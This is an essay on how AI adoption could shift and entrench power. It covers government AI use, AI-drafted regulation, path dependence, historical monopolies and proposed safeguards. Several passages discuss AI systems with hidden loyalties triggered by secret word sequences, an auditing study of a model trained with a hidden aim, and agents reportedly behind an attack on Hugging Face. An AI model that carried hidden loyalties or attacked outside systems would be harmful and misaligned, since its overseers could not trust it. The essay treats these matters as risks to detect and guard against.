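More recent figures make the gap look smaller. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports on a survey of American employees that Gallup conducted in the last quarter of 2025.

| Share of employees | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use AI daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
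| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |
| Use AI frequently, where the organisation has adopted it and managers support it | 65% | 80% |
| Use AI frequently, where the organisation has adopted it and managers give little support | 37% | 44% |

In the second quarter of 2023 only 17 per cent of public employees used AI at all. The large increase since then suggests that government workers are taking up AI. But this measure counts someone who asks a chatbot for help three times a year as a user, so the first row reflects access more than how far AI has become part of people's work. The rows on strategy and frequent use are better indicators of that, and the private sector is ahead on both.

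The averages also make the government look better than a comparison of similar jobs would, because a larger share of its employees work at desks, where people use AI most. In finance, 40 per cent of employees use AI frequently. If a banking supervisor's staff were typical of the public sector, they would be about half as likely to use AI frequently as the people they supervise.

A public body with a good AI system may still fail to act on the system's findings. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field study of a tax department that used a model to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the model had flagged did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for following up on such findings, so its response was slow and inconsistent.

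### What agencies report

US federal agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, about five times as many as in 2023. Large agencies accounted for 76 per cent of these uses, up from 69 per cent a year earlier.

| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses per agency, 2024 | Average uses per agency, 2025 |
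|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 employees) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (fewer than 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

The average number of AI uses rose by about 85 per cent at large agencies and 25 per cent at small ones. This is reasonable evidence that adoption is becoming more uneven, but the number of uses is a crude measure of capacity. Small agencies have fewer kinds of work to automate, and some agencies padded their lists with ordinary statistical software. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet in operation.

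Contractors play a large part in building the AI systems that agencies use. Where agencies disclosed who developed a use of AI, contractors had helped develop 72 per cent of those in full operation, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, so newer projects are more often in-house, or that they may be able to build a prototype but need a supplier to expand it. If the second explanation is right, agencies that adopt AI also come to depend on the companies that supply it.

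Agencies labelled 445 of the uses "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. They have to describe how they test and monitor these systems and handle appeals. Some of this information was missing for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in operation. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

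The definition of high-risk AI also became narrower. In 2024 agencies had to flag any system that significantly influenced a decision, but the test is now whether the system is the decision's "principal basis". Agencies have since removed the high-risk label from 32 uses, nine of them law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. These include software that ranks threats for FBI field offices. An official who reads only the cases at the top of such a ranking may never make a recorded decision about the rest, so "principal basis" is a poor test of how much the software matters.

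The lists also have larger gaps. The Department of Defense and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and the lists leave out AI used through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in 2025. The lists therefore exclude some of the uses that could most shift power within the government.

### Drafting and repealing regulations

In 2025, DOGE proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. Other agencies are developing tools to sort public comments on proposed rules.

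The Department of Transportation also wants AI to write new rules. According to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, an agency lawyer told colleagues that AI could revolutionise how they draft rules. The department planned to use Google's Gemini. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that officials thought AI could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that the general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, expected a draft to take no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained, Zerzan said "We're flooding the zone" and told colleagues that the department didn't even need a very good rule, only one that was "good enough".

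These reports describe what officials hoped to do, and don't establish how many finished rules AI has written or how good they are. The law also slows agencies down. They normally have to publish a proposal, accept comments and answer significant objections, and repealing a rule requires much the same. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a recent change to an air pollution limit. The agency needed three years to change one number, received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation, so producing a draft in 20 minutes would hardly have shortened the process.

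But an agency could also use AI to sort the comments and draft the replies. It would then be able to complete many more rules, while the people who check them worked at their old speed. Suppose overseers can properly examine *k* rules a year and agencies issue *n*. The share that gets a proper examination is

*k*/*n*.

If overseers can examine *k* = 30 rules and agencies issue *n* = 60, overseers examine half of them. If agencies issue 240, the same effort covers only one in eight, and overseers would have to quadruple their capacity to get back to half. An agency can overwhelm a court or a committee in this way, much as lobbyists can flood a small agency with comments.

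### Legislatures

The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious plans to make laws with AI. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to draft laws, suggest amendments and track the effects of existing laws. The government hoped to make laws up to 70 per cent faster. The cabinet controls this office, and the country's assembly, the Federal National Council, is mainly advisory. The plan therefore adds to the capacity of an executive that already had most of the authority.

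The US Congress has been more cautious. In March 2024 the House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because it might leak data, but in September 2025 it announced a trial for up to 6,000 staff. Copilot can summarise a bill or draft a letter, but Congress has nothing like the Transportation Department's plan to hand over most of a core task to AI.

The two branches also differ in staff and information. The executive employs about two million civilians, while Congress has around 20,000 staff, including those of its research and audit offices. Most of the two million don't work on rules, but Caputo notes that even expert committee staff can't match agency specialists, who have spent far longer on each problem. Agencies also produce most of the records that Congress uses to oversee them, so a committee that bought the same AI model as an agency would still not have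 the same information.

Independent regulators used to be a partial check on the president because Congress could protect their leaders from dismissal. The Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Any capacity these regulators gain from AI is now more firmly under the president's control. Caputo also notes that the government is cutting its expert staff and reducing their independence just as it adopts AI. The remaining staff will have less time to check what the AI produces, and employees who can be fired at will have more reason not to object.

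Small public bodies can rely on a larger government for some of their AI tools instead of building everything themselves. The federal government negotiates common software prices for its agencies and runs a shared platform for experimenting with AI. A national government could do the same for its cities, which often lack both the money and the specialists to develop their own systems. But this solution is awkward for a legislature or a court, which would have to examine the executive with tools the executive had chosen.

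McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that states that rebuild their administrations around AI will export their systems and the standards that come with them. Many developing countries already use digital services based on Indian technology, and China has sold its smart city systems abroad. These examples make the argument plausible, though they mostly concern ordinary digital services. A country can also copy another's payment system without adopting its views on privacy.

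### The narrow corridor

A state may be unable to govern if it falls behind on AI, or impossible to restrain if it uses AI too effectively. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, describes a general form of this dilemma. In an interview with Prospect, Robinson distinguished a "despotic Leviathan", which dominates society, from an "absent Leviathan", which society dominates. He gave China as an example of the first and Yemen and Lebanon as examples of the second. Liberty depends on a balance between state and society, which he and Acemoglu call the shackled Leviathan.

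The balance between state and society is hard to keep because both keep changing. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "Red Queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay where she is. As the Cato Institute explains it, when people demand more from the state, it becomes more powerful, and society's ability to control it has to grow as well. The process can take centuries. According to MIT News, Acemoglu and Robinson place parts of Europe at the entrance to the corridor in 511, when the Frankish king Clovis combined Roman administration with Frankish political institutions, 700 years before Magna Carta.

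A ratio with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Let *S* be the power of the state and *C* the power of society to control it. Nobody has measured either, but suppose that both start at 1 and that a country stays in the corridor as long as *S*/*C* is between 0.5 and 2. If AI triples *S* but raises *C* by only a fifth, the ratio becomes 2.5 and society can no longer control the state. If AI instead triples *C* and raises *S* by a fifth, the ratio becomes 0.4 and the state can no longer govern. If both triple, the ratio remains 1, even though the state is three times as powerful.

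Bullock and colleagues apply the theory to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. Such AI could make the state despotic by improving surveillance, or absent by giving companies and other private groups so much capacity that the state loses its legitimacy. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock writes that a government that moves too slowly lets bad actors outmanoeuvre it, while one that moves too fast with too few safeguards invites harmful uses by the state.

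Bullock and colleagues look for these effects at three levels. The first is the individual decision. A benefits officer may accept a form that arrives a day late, while an automated system may reject every late form. The second is the organisation, where one AI system could replace the many offices that a decision now passes through. The third is democratic feedback, the process by which governments learn what citizens want. Their proposals include privacy-protecting technology, human oversight with real influence, and new ways for citizens to take part.

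The theory is useful because it treats a weak state as a danger too, but it simplifies both the state and society. It counts an AI developer as part of "society", yet a stronger developer doesn't necessarily help citizens control the state, and may sell surveillance tools to it. The state also contains several actors. If a president's office becomes much more capable while the legislature and courts don't, the country can move towards despotism even though most public bodies are no stronger than before. A government could also be too weak to regulate a frontier developer but still too powerful for a family trying to contest a benefits decision.

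### AI as an aid to scrutiny

Caputo gives the most detailed hopeful case, arguing that overseers can use AI to understand the government better. He begins with what he calls the capability-accountability trap, in which a government needs experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public find the experts' work hard to follow. Since Congress created the first modern federal regulator in 1887, to oversee the railways, judges have often checked procedure instead of substance. They can see whether an agency kept a record and gave reasons, even if they can't tell whether its air pollution model is right. Over time the procedures themselves have become slow and hard to understand.

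Caputo thinks AI could make agencies more "scrutable", meaning that outsiders could more easily understand what an agency does and who is responsible. He describes scrutability as something like the inverse of Scott's legibility. An agency could publish a chatbot with each proposed rule. The chatbot would explain the rule to a farmer or a nurse, cite the documents behind each answer, and could help them write comments that address the agency's reasoning. Instead of a standard form, people refused a disability benefit could get a letter explaining which evidence was missing.

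Caputo proposes a tool for Congress that answers questions about the records behind a rule. Suppose a rule costs $500 million and is expected to prevent 50 deaths. If the agency values each life saved at $12 million, the benefits are $600 million and the rule looks worthwhile. At $9 million per life, the benefits fall to $450 million, which is less than the cost. The agency's chosen figure may be deep in an appendix, but a legislator's assistant could find it in a minute with such a tool. The legislator could then argue about the value of a life, which is a political question, without repeating the agency's analysis.

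The agency would control the chatbot that explains its own proposal, so it might play down the costs. Caputo suggests that the law require it to present the best alternatives fairly, and that independent reviewers check samples of its answers. He also proposes three changes to administrative law:

- Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on, covering its purpose, data, tests, monitoring and later changes.
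- They would have to give notice when an update materially changes the results.
- Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had checked the system, although people could still challenge specific flaws.

An AI system that decides all of an agency's claims can affect far more people than one official can. If it decides two million claims a year, an update that lowers the approval rate by one percentage point means 20,000 more refusals a year, even though nobody has changed the rules. This scale can also help claimants. Correcting one biased official on appeal may change little, but if a court orders the agency to fix the system, every later claimant benefits.

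Caputo thinks agencies could build a basic version of the dossier with existing technology, but it is still a proposal. Agencies already have to report safeguards for high-impact systems in the federal lists of AI uses, and most of those entries are incomplete, which is a reason for caution. The dossier would have more force than the lists because people could use its gaps against the agency in court. It would also require contractors to disclose how their systems work, and Caputo expects some to resist by claiming trade secrets.

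Officials tend to defer to automated systems, so Caputo proposes that agencies record how often each official overrules the AI and how long each review takes. An official who approves 300 refusals in an afternoon and never overrules the AI is evidently not reviewing them.

Caputo also acknowledges that AI can't make legislators oversee agencies if they don't want to. Some prefer to let an agency take the blame for an unpopular decision. Congress could ask its own audit and research offices to build the oversight tools, and Caputo considers the cost modest compared with what is at stake.

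## When influence becomes hard to reverse, and what could prevent it

A legislature that goes five years without building oversight tools can still build them in the sixth, but the rules made in the meantime may be hard to change. According to the fifth premise, rules that early adopters have influenced preserve or enlarge the lead that gave those adopters their influence.

Suppose followers close a share *f* of a lead each year, and a favourable rule restores a share *g*. After *t* years, a lead of *L* months becomes

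*L* × (1 − *f* + *g*)^*t*.

If *f* is 0.25 and there is no such rule, a 24-month lead shrinks to about 8 months in four years. If a rule restores 20 per cent a year (*g* = 0.20), the lead shrinks only to about 20 months over the same period, and if it restores 30 per cent, the lead grows to 29 months. Repealing the rule would bring *g* back to zero, so the effect depends largely on how long the rule stays in force.

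### Rules that create their own defenders

Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) explains why political arrangements tend to last. A process has increasing returns if each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. Economists studying technology had found four causes: high start-up costs, learning through use, the advantage of using what others use, and people's wish to back the likely winner.

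The audit record in the earlier insurance example could have all four. Insurers pay to build the systems, and their staff learn to run them. Software companies and auditors then design their services around the record, and everyone plans for it to stay. Rivals that once opposed the rule may now defend it, because they have already paid to comply and repeal would spare new competitors that expense.

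Pierson argues that increasing returns are especially strong in politics. A dissatisfied customer can go to another shop, but a company can't choose which laws apply to it. Politicians care most about the next election. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, dismissed the long-term finances of the state pension system as "some other guy's problem". Any one of several bodies can usually block a repeal. People with authority can also use it to change the rules and give themselves more, until their opponents give up.

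Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after founding. Some organisations therefore last a very long time, but the other 21 did not stay that large for even fifty years. The study also left out associations that never became large.

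The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that harmful lock-in should be rare if people can foresee it, because investors profit from backing the better long-term option. Pierson replies that this argument may hold for products but not for institutions, since nobody can patent a better voting system or raise venture capital for it. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that people have come to apply the concept to almost any process in which they can claim to find increasing returns. Evidence for premise 5 has to show that changing a rule became harder as people adapted to it. Showing that the rule has lasted isn't enough, because it may simply be a good rule.

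Rules that are hard to change can also work against early adopters. Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890, and it is still in force although many powerful companies would have welcomed its repeal. Early adopters gain most from this resistance to change where few rules exist yet, as was true of frontier AI until recently. Even in that field, New York's legislators agreed to rewrite their AI law within months of passing it. The law had few defenders because no company had yet built its compliance systems around it. It is too early to tell whether American state laws on frontier AI will become harder to change.

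### How AI could entrench power

Stead and Hobbs list five ways AI could make extreme power concentration last. One is unitary leadership, in which loyal AI systems free a president or chief executive from depending on the generals, senior officials or directors who could remove him. But he would still depend on the people who train the systems, repair the data centres and supply the chips. These people could become a new ruling coalition, at least until AI could do their work too.

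A self-reinforcing lead in AI could also leave rival countries or companies too weak to challenge the leader. The leading AI developer has changed often, which is a good reason to doubt that any company has such a lead now, but this doesn't rule one out in the 2030s.

Values could become locked in if AI systems went on applying them after the people who chose them had died or changed their minds. 80,000 Hours points out that AI systems could preserve a dictator's aims indefinitely after the dictator's death. Each generation of AI would have to pass the values on to the next. If each had a 99 per cent chance of doing so faithfully, and there were two generations a year, the values would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of lasting fifty years. Developers who wanted to preserve the values could improve those odds by checking each new generation. If they raised the chance for each generation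 to 99.9 per cent, the values would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting fifty years.

A society may also become unable to function without AI. This alone doesn't give power to any particular company. Rich countries can't function without electricity either, which is why their governments regulate electricity companies closely. Dependence entrenches a supplier's power only if the government can't replace the supplier, take over its systems or set its terms. But if the government itself uses AI to run the country, the public may have no way to replace that government.

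The remaining mechanism is human redundancy. People have had some influence over rulers and employers because those in power needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation. If AI can replace these contributions, people lose a means of resistance they have relied on for centuries.

### If nobody needs people's work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, develop this argument by comparing AI with oil. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers, customers and taxpayers, and because they can affect who stays in power. A government that relies on income taxes benefits from good schools, since educated people earn more, but one that relies on oil has less reason to build them. Many oil states do neglect their people, and Drago and Laine expect the same from governments that rely on taxes from automated companies.

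They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while they put oil's share at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. It would be a warning sign if other countries started to depend on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue.

But they also cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that counts against a simple version of their theory. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s.

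| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Public services | Expanded rapidly | Barely exist outside the security services |

Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how rulers judge threats to their power. People who contribute little revenue can therefore still get schools and hospitals if the ruler has reason to fear them. In democracies, governments rarely dare to cut pensions because retired people vote, even though they do no paid work. *When rentier patronage breaks down* finds that young people in the Gulf monarchies who are shut out of government jobs have become politically important, and links this to unrest since the late 2000s. These young people can still offer their labour in the private sector, but there they compete with low-paid migrants.

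People would lose all their leverage only if AI replaced soldiers and police as well as workers, or if voting stopped mattering. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these changes could happen together. It says that people keep large institutions working in their interests explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions can't run without them. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

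Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost one kind of influence, their other kinds would weaken too. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending now accounts for about 70 per cent of GDP. If wages fell, people would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which might make wages harder to defend. Competition would be enough to cause this, even if no AI system sought power and no person planned a coup, because organisations that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't.

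*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader's rough notes on the paper, objects that if AI systems do what their owners want, income moves from wages to capital, but people still own the capital. The heads of leading governments and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. The writer therefore thinks that the paper's scenario either requires AI that doesn't do what people want, or ends with power concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials.

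This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it barely weakens premise 5. If the writer is right, the outcome is likely to be closer to this argument's prediction than to what Kulveit and colleagues fear most. The writer also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but that helps only if people can still strike, vote or protest effectively once they are sure they need to.

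Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows the process, such as conflict and organised resistance. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Some American cities, for example, voted to restrict data centres when AI was still far from replacing most workers. Jedlička's historical comparisons suggest that resistance is likely, but not that it will succeed. He expects resistance to change events in ways that are hard to predict, and it could provoke a government into using the surveillance people feared.

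### Three companies that lost their power

The East India Company, the American railroads and Standard Oil all gained an early advantage and used it to influence the rules they worked under. All of them eventually lost their power, but they are famous partly because of how they lost it, so we can't infer from them how often powerful companies lose power.

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. After military victories in Bengal, the company gained the right to collect taxes there in 1765. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and men who had grown rich in India bought seats in the House of Commons. The company ruled large parts of India for 93 years.

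The company was vulnerable because Parliament could revise its charter, which for long periods came up for renewal every twenty years. British merchants who wanted to trade with India lobbied against the monopoly, and Parliament ended most of it in 1813 and the rest in 1833. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled. British forces suppressed the rebellion, but the following year Parliament transferred the company's territories to the Crown.

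A charter with an end date would work just as well against a company that uses AI, but a soldiers' rebellion would not work if the company's army consisted of machines. The outcome also shows that government control can be a risky remedy. Indians had not chosen the British government that replaced the company either, and they did not gain independence until 1947.

American railroads received roughly 130 million acres of federal land between 1850 and 1871. Many farmers had only one line within reach and had to pay what it charged. They organised, and several states set maximum rates in the 1870s. The Supreme Court upheld these limits in 1877 but ruled in 1886 that states couldn't regulate traffic between states. Congress responded by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

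In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, arguing that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Five years later the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress gave it that power in 1906, about forty years after the railroads had become dominant. Lorries later took much of the railroads' traffic, but Congress kept most of its controls on the railroads until around 1980. In 1935, with the railroads' support, it had put lorry companies under the same commission, and most of those controls also lasted until around 1980. Of the three cases, this one best supports premise 5, because regulation meant to restrain the railroads came to protect them from lorry companies.

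The railroads' opponents relied mainly on votes. Strikes were less successful, and in 1894 the federal government, with Olney as attorney general, used a court order and troops to break a national railway strike. Automating the railroads would therefore not have removed their opponents' main remedy, which was voting. But it took 19 years to turn a weak regulator into a strong one, and AI companies change much faster than railroads did.

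Standard Oil, founded in 1870, controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining within roughly a decade. It obtained secret discounts from railroads, which also passed it information about competitors' shipments. When Ohio's supreme court ordered the company's trust to dissolve in 1892, its owners reorganised under the more lenient laws of New Jersey. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to split into 34 companies. Its shareholders received shares in all of them. By then Standard Oil had held its power for about thirty years, though new oilfields had helped competitors reduce its share of refining to around 65 per cent.

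The journalist Ida Tarbell turned the public against Standard Oil with a series of articles that began in 1902. According to her autobiography, some of her evidence came from a boy whose job was to burn old records at one of the company's plants. He noticed the name of his Sunday school teacher, an independent refiner, on papers about the refiner's shipments. He saved the papers and gave them to his teacher, who passed them on to Tarbell. An AI agent assigned to delete records would have no such personal tie to prompt it to save them. Curbing Standard Oil's power also required a free press, a government willing to sue and independent courts. AI doesn't automatically remove these, but they could all fall behind.

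### Safeguards for each premise

Proposals for preventing concentration can weaken the argument at different steps. The table gives the main ones, arranged by the premise they mostly affect.

| Premise | Safeguard | Status in late 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uneven absorption | Technical capacity in oversight bodies | The US government is adopting AI but also cutting expert staff | High salaries, and a more capable state can misuse its capacity |
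| 2. Seeing, deciding and acting better | Audits for hidden loyalties | Experimental; Illinois will require general safety audits from 2028 | Auditors need access to company secrets |
| 3. A lasting lead | Wider access to strong models | Open models are a few months behind; developers restrict some cyber abilities | More people can misuse them |
| 3. A lasting lead | Competition law | Cases against large technology companies take years | It may discourage cooperation on safety |
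| 4. Influence over rules | Transparency and whistleblower protection | Law in California; New York's law lacks whistleblower protection | Less confidentiality, and cautious companies may promise less |
| 4. Influence over rules | Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them voluntarily | Evaluators may come to side with the company |
| 4. Influence over rules | Contract terms | The Department of War demands "all lawful uses" | Private suppliers may restrict an elected government |
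| 5. Rules that preserve the lead | Expiry dates | The state laws discussed earlier mostly rely on later amendment | Uncertainty, and good rules may lapse too |

An oversight body with its own engineers and computers can check a company's claims and doesn't have to rely on the company's explanation. This narrows the gap in absorption between them and makes it harder for the company to gain influence through exclusive knowledge. Even a few well-placed experts can help a lot, because one person who can spot a missing test may be more useful than ten who can't. But such people are hard to keep when AI developers can pay several times as much.

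Audits for hidden loyalties would check whether an AI system secretly serves its developer or some other person. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such a loyalty, because the model may change its behaviour only after a particular sequence of words. If that sequence is six words long and drawn from 10,000 common words, there are 10²⁴ possibilities, too many to test. Auditors therefore also have to examine the model's internal workings and training data.

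An experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), suggests that this can work. They trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. The result shows how much auditors' access matters, but the hidden aim was artificial, and a determined insider might hide a loyalty better. 80,000 Hours also recommends stronger internal security, so that fewer people could insert a loyalty.

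Wider access shortens the time when only a few organisations can use a new ability. Where public release would be dangerous, 80,000 Hours suggests giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. But access alone doesn't ensure that organisations absorb the technology, so this safeguard depends on the one that addresses premise 1.

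Competition law can block a merger, forbid exclusive contracts or break up a company, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The AI industry changed greatly in those four years. Competition law is therefore better suited to lasting advantages, such as control of chips or cloud computing, than to a four-month lead in models.

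Competition law can also hinder attempts to balance power. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain together over how AI companies use their work. They ask competition authorities to confirm that this would be legal, since sellers who agree on terms can otherwise look like a cartel. Such groups would give people some leverage that doesn't depend on having a job, but that leverage would shrink if developers could train their models just as well on AI-generated material.

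Transparency laws make officials less dependent on what a company chooses to tell them, and whistleblower protection makes it safer for insiders to correct a false account. This protection matters more as organisations employ fewer people. In the earlier example of five people who know about a plan, raising each person's chance of exposing it from 1 to 10 per cent raises the chance of a leak from about 5 to 41 per cent. But a department with no human staff has no one to report wrongdoing, so overseers would need a right to read the AI agents' logs.

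Dario Amodei's proposal of September 2026 would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see unreleased models and how staff use them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is there every day could notice things a company would leave out of a report. But the companies made these promises voluntarily and could withdraw them. It also matters a great deal who chooses and pays the evaluators.

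American regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to investigate what its supervisors had missed. In 2009 he reported that they had often been too deferential to the banks. The same could happen to evaluators placed inside AI companies. Rotating them between companies might reduce this problem, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

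Contract terms can limit what a government does with AI, or what a supplier can demand of a government. A clause that requires the supplier to return data in a usable format makes it easier for the government to leave, so the supplier has less power to impose new terms. Clauses that restrict how the government uses AI are more fragile, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed. A law that forbids mass surveillance is a more legitimate way to bind a government than a supplier's policy, but the legislature must be willing to pass it.

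Those who defend an existing rule normally win if the legislature does nothing, but if the rule expires after, say, five years, they have to persuade the legislature to renew it. The East India Company's charter had to be renewed in this way, which gave Parliament opportunities to change its terms. Expiry dates work best for technical details that will become outdated, such as the amount of computing power at which a model counts as frontier. They are riskier for basic protections, because an industry that wants less regulation would only have to wait for the protections to expire.

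### The case for fewer developers and tighter control

Dispersing power also has dangers. 80,000 Hours describes three ways concentration could reduce other risks from AI. A single developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, war between great powers would be impossible if one country held all the power, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons or other dangerous technology.

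Misuse becomes more likely as more organisations gain a dangerous ability, because a large group of users is likely to contain someone reckless, just as a large staff is likely to contain a whistleblower. If five organisations have the ability and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the probability that at least one does is about 0.5 per cent. With 1,000 organisations, it is about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each organisation acts independently.

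A developer without rivals would also lose little by pausing, whereas one in a race, such as OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, has a reason to resume too soon. But the attack also shows why it is useful to have several independent organisations. Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible, and if there had been only one organisation, nobody outside it could have reported the attack.

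80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could manage these risks without giving one actor so much power. It adds that a struggle to become the sole developer could make competition more reckless, because the consequences of losing would be so much worse. Drago and Laine would try to weaken the case for centralising AI by making society harder to attack, for instance through stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease. They would then spread AI more widely and strengthen democratic institutions. This order makes sense, but defences may take years to build, and AI could spread to dangerous users before those defences are ready.

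The trade-off is much milder for ordinary uses of AI. A small insurer or a tenants' association can use a capable model without anyone having access to its most dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. Developers already separate ordinary uses from dangerous ones to some extent when they release a model that refuses advanced cyber requests. The hardest cases are abilities that an overseer needs and an attacker could misuse, such as finding weaknesses in software. For these, giving access to a limited number of courts, regulators and auditors is safer than publication or exclusive use, though they would have to protect the systems from theft.

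Concentrated power could also be benevolent. 80,000 Hours mentions that completely secure rulers would have less reason to repress people, and that AI might make everyone rich. It doesn't find these arguments very convincing, because such rulers would also have no reason to keep their promises. People would have to hope that their rulers were good and stayed good, and would have no way to replace them if they weren't.

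Tighter government control may also shift power to officials instead of dispersing it. 80,000 Hours warns that more oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The danger is greatest if one minister receives the reports, approves the models and directs the security services. The danger is smaller if legislators, courts and independent auditors all receive the same information and can act on it separately. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the auditors report to the companies' own boards. Having several overseers costs more and leads to more disagreement, and a company may have to answer the same question three times.
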